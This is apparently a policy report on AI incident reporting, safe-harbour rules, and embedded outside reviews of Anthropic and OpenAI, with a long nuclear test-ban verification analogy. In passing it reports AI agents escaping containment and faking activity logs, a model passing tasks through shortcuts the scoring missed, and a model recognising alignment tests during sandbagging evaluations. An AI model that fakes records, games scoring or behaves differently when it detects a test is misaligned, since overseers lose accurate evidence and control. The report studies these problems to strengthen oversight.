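The OECD's criteria would help officials file incidents from many countries in one database, but a report on an escaped model also needs these details about the test. Labs can supply them later only if they still have the evidence. Hoefer notes that the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. GovAI proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The faked activity logs show why the agents' own records can't be the only evidence.

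OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the breach but limited them to studying the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report explained much more about the models' behaviour than about the organisation testing them. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and these would have to cover the company's decisions.

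The EU has the strongest powers to investigate. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model directly, appoint independent experts and seek access, including to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that by December the Office was preparing formal cases that could open within weeks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

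### Who learns the result

An incident report prevents little if only one official sees it. GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix each failure, regulators to check that they have done it, and someone to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons can help labs find incidents of their own, as it did after OpenAI's disclosure, when they knew what to search for. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could carry such lessons between labs, but the Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that details of its use were unclear.

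Laws limit what governments can share. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict how states share what they learn about labs' internal use of models, even though the federal government is better equipped to judge national security threats. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American and European regulators could use that provision to compare incidents without publishing them.

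Most other governments would need much less information. A notice sent through the incident channel that the US and China have agreed to set up could give the time, the type of event, its severity and whether the danger continues. The notice would be easier to write if labs already recorded those facts in a common form.

### The lab that looks hardest reports most

The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many it has and how many it finds:

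reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Take two imaginary labs that report everything they detect.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 8 | 4 |

A lab that monitors its models poorly can have twice as many incidents as a careful lab but report half as many. If customers or regulators penalise labs according to the number reported, the careful lab can improve its standing by monitoring its models less. A common standard should therefore require each lab to say how much of its agents' activity it checks, and how. Readers could then tell whether a low count reflects few incidents or little monitoring.

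Other labs' silence was misleading in July, when KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that others might have had failures too, and Meta and Google later disclosed their own. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the two labs facing the first European cases. The AI Office might well have investigated them however they had behaved, given what their models did, but other labs could conclude that disclosing failures gets a lab investigated.

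A candid report is also useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the lab, since it may state what engineers knew and when. The criminal risk seems limited for now. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself. Civil claims and regulatory fines would still worry the lab's lawyers.

A shared standard could include a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of reporting in good faith. GovAI recommends a trial. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024, and also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part honestly. In mid-November, the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that labs would report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House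 Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The advice was only to federal agencies, so labs could still face legal action from state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and the EU.

### What aviation did about it

American aviation has dealt with a version of this problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

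The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began running what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of unsafe events. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the people who can fix urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

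The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the fine or suspension for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the person:

- broke the rule inadvertently
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and did not show a lack of competence
- has had no violation in the previous five years
- sent NASA a report within ten days

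Pilots often have to file before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything, so filing is an easy precaution. The immunity is narrow enough that a reckless pilot can't rely on it. The system has received more than two million reports, which suggests that confidentiality and limited immunity together can persuade people to report their own mistakes.

AI labs could copy aviation's neutral recipient and narrow immunity. NIST would be a more natural counterpart to NASA than the NSA would, because NIST has no enforcement role. But removing a lab's name from a report would rarely hide its identity, because there are only a handful of frontier labs, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A description of an unusual model or test could identify the developer to anyone in the industry.

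Pilots also usually know when they have had a close call, whereas a lab may have to search millions of lines of records to find one. Immunity makes it safer to report a known incident but doesn't cover the cost of searching for unknown ones, so labs would still need a minimum standard of monitoring. Staff are more like pilots, since an engineer who has seen a near miss could report it confidentially even if managers preferred not to. SB 53 already includes some whistleblower protections.

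Airlines must report crashes separately from the confidential reporting system, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates them and publishes its findings. AI has no equivalent, and immunity for near misses would be harder to defend if nobody had to answer for serious incidents.

Confidentiality also makes reports less useful to a foreign government, which cannot check an anonymous account or tell whether the same lab has failed repeatedly. Labs could report near misses in confidence to a neutral body and report serious control incidents to their own governments, with the lab identified. Governments could then exchange short notices of the serious incidents, as they do for nuclear accidents with cross-border effects, while the more candid near-miss reports stayed within each country.

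## What can outside reviewers see and establish inside a lab?

Labs write their own transparency and incident reports, so readers who distrust a lab need someone else to check the reports. A reviewer with an ordinary account can show that a released model does something dangerous. To check what a lab does with its unreleased models, a reviewer needs access to documents, records and conversations inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more of this access in late 2026. Both can still remove evidence from the published results, so the public may learn what a reviewer concluded without being able to judge whether it was right.

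### Six levels of access

| Access | What a reviewer can confirm | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the model | The released product does, or refuses, a particular thing | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Use without safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability that testers managed to draw out | Whether it has abilities they missed, and how the lab uses it |
| Internal documents | The lab's private analysis supports its public claims | Whether the documents are complete and staff follow them |
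| Staff interviews | How people made decisions, and where else to look | Anything that staff don't know or won't discuss |
| Records of training and internal use | What models did over a certain period, including things nobody reported | Events outside that period or missing from the logs |
| Continuous presence | Daily practice matches written policy | Work that the lab deliberately hides or does elsewhere |

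Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a tester gets a model to carry out a cyberattack, the model is clearly capable of one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget.

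Scores can also be too high. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had passed some tasks by taking shortcuts that the scoring did not catch, and discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours.

In its guidance, OpenAI asks reviewers to state whether a test is meant to show that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that it outperforms another model. It also asks them to record the test conditions, much as a shared transparency standard would require, and to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked questions and faulty tasks. The guidance leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model tends to work against its developer.

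That question is hard to answer by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Apollo does embedded reviews itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the year's incidents support it.

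Internal documents can show how much a public statement leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to a factor of two.

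In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that the lab uses as an early warning.

Reviewers who rely on documents and interviews still depend on the lab. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, all of which Anthropic supplied. Records of what models did are harder to shape after the fact, but someone has to choose which records to hand over, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation.

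### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The test included information suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI's guidance, GPT-5.5 still scored 100 per cent on two versions of the test and 99.6 per cent on another task.

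Apollo could also read GPT-5.5's reasoning. In 52 per cent of the samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control versions. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have reported a simple pass. The reasoning makes that pass less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse when it thought nobody was checking.

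Access to models' written reasoning is therefore very useful to reviewers, as long as it continues to include what affects the models' behaviour. Records of internal use provide a separate check because they cover real work that a model is less likely to mistake for a test, but both checks are incomplete.

### The auditing paper and its four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed plan for turning such access into an audit. It defines an audit as a check on both a developer's claims and its practices, using deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole company, including its internal use of models, its defences against theft and how it makes safety decisions. The risks considered include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, stolen models and social harms such as addiction to AI.

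Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assess a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
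| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors might need evidence from models' inner workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. How much of each they need depends on the audit's scope and level. A correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model changes. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change constantly.

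The step up to AAL-4 matters most for an agreement between rivals, because each government might suspect the other of helping its labs deceive their auditors. Nobody can yet perform an AAL-4 audit, so a treaty written soon would have to combine weaker audits with other evidence, such as data centre inspections.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. They have carried out the promise quite differently.

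| Reviewer and lab | Subject | People and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developer's control | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
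| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring | Two planned assessments | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Continuing collaboration | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

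Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic is also working, on more limited terms, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's team has Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the lab's own risk-assessment staff, according to a Ukrainian report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

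METR has less authority at Anthropic than examiners have at a bank. Examiners can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The assessors see much that outsiders usually have not, including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and monitoring systems. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish anything about that model. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about a model while only OpenAI's staff have it.

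Assessors' access to staff is also disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices and thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its obligation under the Accord to use an outside auditor, but has not met its chief executive's September pledge.

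Some terms of the OpenAI reviews are still worth copying. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

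Apollo has also agreed on four claims to test, including that models have not attempted to subvert control during internal use. Such a claim is far more useful to an outsider than a general statement that a lab takes safety seriously, because it can turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building every such review around claims that a reviewer can verify or falsify.

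Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks this gets the order wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that labs' safety claims are too vague to verify and that no lab's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants reviewers to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. A lab that drafts the claims can leave out the awkward ones, but if every reviewer pursues different questions, nobody can compare the labs. A shared standard could require tests of the same few claims at every lab and reserve some of the reviewers' time for whatever they choose to investigate.

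METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was close to a common review, because competing labs gave one reviewer the same kinds of access. Each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab and then published a joint account containing only what the labs had approved, which limited what the public learned. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than waiting for a model release.

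### What eleven weeks produced

On 5 November, METR published the first big result of the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

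The reviewers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. An outsider with only public information could not have made these estimates as confidently.

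Readers can't retrace most of the reasoning, however. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's notice, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The categories announced in October were much narrower, but the work began in August, so older terms may have applied.

The work took about 28 person-weeks in total. That may be enough to answer one difficult question about a lab, but the kind of audit Brundage and colleagues describe would have to answer dozens.

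### Who pays, who chooses and who is qualified

Auditors paid by their clients depend on them. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious form of this problem. METR is funded by donations and took no fee from Anthropic, though labs give it free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and office space. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

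A reviewer who takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

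METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply say what labs want. In May 2026, it publicly found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. But Anthropic could accept that criticism without giving up much. A finding that required it to postpone a valuable model would be a much harder test of both METR and Anthropic.

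Goodfire's position is less independent. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes outside assessments that test a developer's claims by different methods from those that add to the developer's own capacity. Goodfire's work seems to be the second kind, since it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It may make the models safer, but a government shouldn't count it as an independent check.

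In all these arrangements the lab chooses its reviewer, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on site. OpenAI can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to keep out a troublesome investigator. The Accord does not stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so the proposed rules would apply to some of them.

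A shortage of expertise, as well as money, limits the supply of auditors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it works in both Anthropic and OpenAI, a sign that few organisations can do this job. The Accord's other signatories must also appoint auditors by 31 December. If they can't hire an experienced one, they may settle for a firm that can check paperwork but doesn't know how a model might deceive its testers.

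### Secrets, and how reviewers would protect them

Labs limit what reviewers see and publish, as they limit their own reports, to keep information from attackers and competitors. Secrecy towards competitors can also serve safety. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. A public account of how one lab doubled its pace might help others do the same.

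Each new reviewer with deep access also gives thieves another target and may give a model another place to escape from. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Also in August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside partners.

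Reviewers reply that they can manage these risks without giving up access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers directly involved see facts about unreleased models, which they refer to by code names. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the lab's premises, or having AI summarise what auditors may not read directly. OpenAI's assessors already work on site using the company's equipment.

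These measures deal with leaks, but they don't make published results easier to check. Cotra argues for openness because labs learn about one another's safety methods mostly from what they publish, since private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Published evidence also exposes reviewers who are incompetent or too friendly. Her argument is strongest for methods of monitoring and testing, which a lab can usually describe without revealing how it trains its models. It is weaker for the evidence in METR's November report, because the dangerous fact may itself have been the trade secret.

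### What a foreign government could infer

Suppose that an American reviewer finds no sign that an American lab has broken an agreed limit. How much this should reassure another government depends on how often the reviewer would clear a lab that was cheating. If m is that chance, and the government starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of a breach, then

chance of a breach after a clean report = 0.3m ÷ (0.3m + 0.7c)

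where c is the chance that an honest lab gets a clean report. The table sets c at 90 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that a cheating lab gets a clean report | Chance of a breach, given a clean report |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the last row, the reviewer clears cheating labs as often as honest ones, so its report is no evidence of whether a lab is honest. An ally that worried mainly about careless companies might put METR near the top of the table. Beijing would worry more about a lab cheating with its government's help, and would put METR near the bottom. METR's official ties could widen the gap between these ratings. It partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but it also belongs to an AI safety consortium run by the US agency NIST.

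Even a friendly government should read a favorable report narrowly. A good result from Transluce would support the claim that some of OpenAI's alignment tests worked on certain released models over six weeks. It wouldn't show that OpenAI was keeping to a limit on training, or that it had no other models. An unfavorable finding is more believable, since a compliant reviewer would have little reason to invent it. METR's finding of rapid acceleration fits this reasoning slightly less well, because it supported the argument Anthropic's chief executive was already making that AI was developing too fast.

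Governments might trust a review more if their own experts could read the redacted evidence in confidence. The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade has sought this access from Anthropic, which refused its request for METR's full report in a letter of 4 December. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. In the committee chair's reply the same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A Chinese regulator making the same request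 would start from a much weaker position than this committee, which belongs to the parliament of an allied country whose government already tests Anthropic's models.

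## Did scientific cooperation make nuclear agreements easier?

American and Soviet scientists helped end a long dispute over whether Soviet nuclear tests broke a treaty. The case is the strongest precedent for technical groundwork between rivals, because the dispute depended on a measurement and a private American group began working with the Soviets before the US government was willing to. The scientists gave both governments methods they could use once they wanted an agreement, but had less influence on whether the governments wanted one.

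### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the choice of limit had little to do with verification. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

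The limit did not take effect until April 1976. In the meantime, the US tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this was a shallow treaty, because both sides had probably collected the data they needed from bigger explosions before the limit took effect.

Neither country ratified the treaty, but both said they were keeping to it. In 1976 American monitors began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons for Soviet tests. President Carter complained privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

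### How a tremor becomes a yield

An underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the Earth. The first to arrive are usually P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as sound does the air. A seismologist measures the amplitude of the P wave, A, and the duration of one cycle, T, and calculates

magnitude = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + C

where C corrects for distance. The result is an average over many stations. One whole step in magnitude means waves ten times larger.

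To turn magnitude into yield, seismologists plot the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know and fit a line:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Under the American test site in Nevada, the upper mantle is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. A bomb exploded there therefore produces a larger signal than the same bomb in Nevada, and the Nevada line overestimates its yield. American officials had evidence of this from 1965, when the US exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada line gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

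*Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, gives a line for each site, with yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield)
- Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(yield)

The Soviet explosion of 14 September 1988 had a magnitude of 6.03, according to Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*. The Nevada line gives

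log₁₀(yield) = (6.03 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 2.51, or about 325 kilotons

and the Kazakhstan line gives

log₁₀(yield) = (6.03 − 4.45) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.05, or about 113 kilotons

The same reading could mean a test at more than twice the limit or one comfortably within it. This explosion's yield can be checked separately because American scientists were at the site. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a press report that the American on-site measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one was 122.

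The comparison is slightly rough because both lines describe explosions below 150 kilotons, so 325 kilotons is an extrapolation, and because the two sources average station readings differently. A magnitude discrepancy of 0.05 would change the Kazakhstan estimate by about 16 per cent, far too little to close the gap.

### Half a correction

By 1977 the US government accepted that it needed to correct for geology, and the argument moved to the size of the correction. Officials subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, say that the evidence at the time supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk, and they favour about 0.45. Jack Evernden had helped to discover the difference between the sites, so he was defending his own work. They use a slightly different line for large Nevada explosions, log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.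 Applied to the same Soviet test, it gives:

| Correction subtracted from 6.03 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 387 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official figure | 218 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 106 kilotons |

With the official correction, a test that both sides measured at around 120 kilotons would have looked like a clear violation.

Evernden and Marsh say that the government never explained its choice. Van der Vink and Paine describe a deliberate one, in which a panel advising the Air Force's monitors took a low figure to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. That policy is reasonable for an intelligence agency that fears missing a violation, but it is a bad way to decide whether to accuse somebody because it makes false accusations more likely. Two governments that agree on a test for violations also have to agree on whether they would rather miss some violations or make some false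 accusations.

### What a cheat could hide

Even a correct formula for estimating a test's yield gives only a range. American officials said their method had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300. But a state planning a 300-kiloton test would have had only about one chance in 40 of its test being measured at 150 or less.

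Smaller violations are easier to hide. With the same uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test would pass as legal about one time in five. If the errors were independent, though, the chance of five such tests all passing would be only about one in 3,000. A sustained programme of cheating would therefore almost certainly have been detected, even though an occasional violation might have been missed.

Random errors average out in this way, but a wrong correction for geology does not, since it pushes every estimate in the same direction. Different kinds of wave also help with random error only. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

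e^(ln K ÷ √n)

For K = 2, combining two methods reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made it easier to combine methods. To remove the shared error, the Americans needed to know the true yield of some Soviet explosions.

The original treaty had already required each side to hand over data on two tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. Senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and the United States could not get the data that would have eased their doubts until they approved it. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

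### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the US joined, but the Reagan administration declined. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had known Gorbachev since they were students, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site. Moscow's earlier refusal to accept a handful of inspections a year had kept underground tests out of the 1963 test-ban treaty, as von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues recall in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (2025).

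In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a halt in testing. Scientists from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, according to their own account, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

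The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* that the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to measure at first, because Gorbachev's moratorium was still in force. They could still record how well the local rock carried seismic waves. One of the American seismologists said in *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*, in the same newspaper, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science. Gorbachev was campaigning for a test ban, but the recordings were useful regardless of his motives.

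The project was private only on the American side. The Soviet government endorsed the agreement after its leadership debated it, with some members of the Politburo, the ruling committee, objecting to opening up when the Americans were not doing the same. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a news report from that July, reports that Velikhov attributed the project's non-governmental form to Washington, which had made no such proposal of its own.

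On 8 August Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, showed the first seismogram to the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. House leaders dropped the measure in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, and in return Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve the threshold treaty. The seismogram was part of a campaign that won a smaller concession than its organisers wanted.

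In 1987 members of Congress proposed a dozen official American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. Van der Vink and Paine report that the White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In 1988 university seismologists and the US Geological Survey made their own arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for a network that was to grow to about 20 stations.

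### The Joint Verification Experiment

Official talks on verifying the limits began in November 1987, and yield was the contentious issue, according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*. The United States wanted to rely on CORRTEX, an on-site technique in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. American officials claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons, and the method cannot measure a secret test because someone has to prepare the hole.

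Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that seismic methods could measure the yield of nuclear tests about as well as CORRTEX, an on-site method, once each side had calibrated the other's test site. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages because time spent on it would delay a complete test ban.

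In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's explosions, on 17 August 1988 in Nevada and on 14 September in Kazakhstan. In Nevada, the American instrument, CORRTEX, reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviets' distant seismic stations gave 140. The Soviet news agency pointed out that the American instrument had recorded an American violation. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and they were probably right, because a reading a few per cent over the limit is well within the method's error.

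The experiment also supported estimates that scientists had made from far away. Ringdal and Marshall calculated 115 kilotons for the Soviet explosion using stations abroad and a single calibration point from 1965. Of the 79 Soviet tests they list at that site between April 1976 and the end of 1988, seven have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and the highest is 189. These estimates don't prove that every Soviet test was legal, but the two countries had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, and a 10 per cent error in the yield assumed for the 1965 explosion would shift every estimate by 10 per cent. The estimates look consistent with testing up to the limit and show no sign of routine tests at twice that size.

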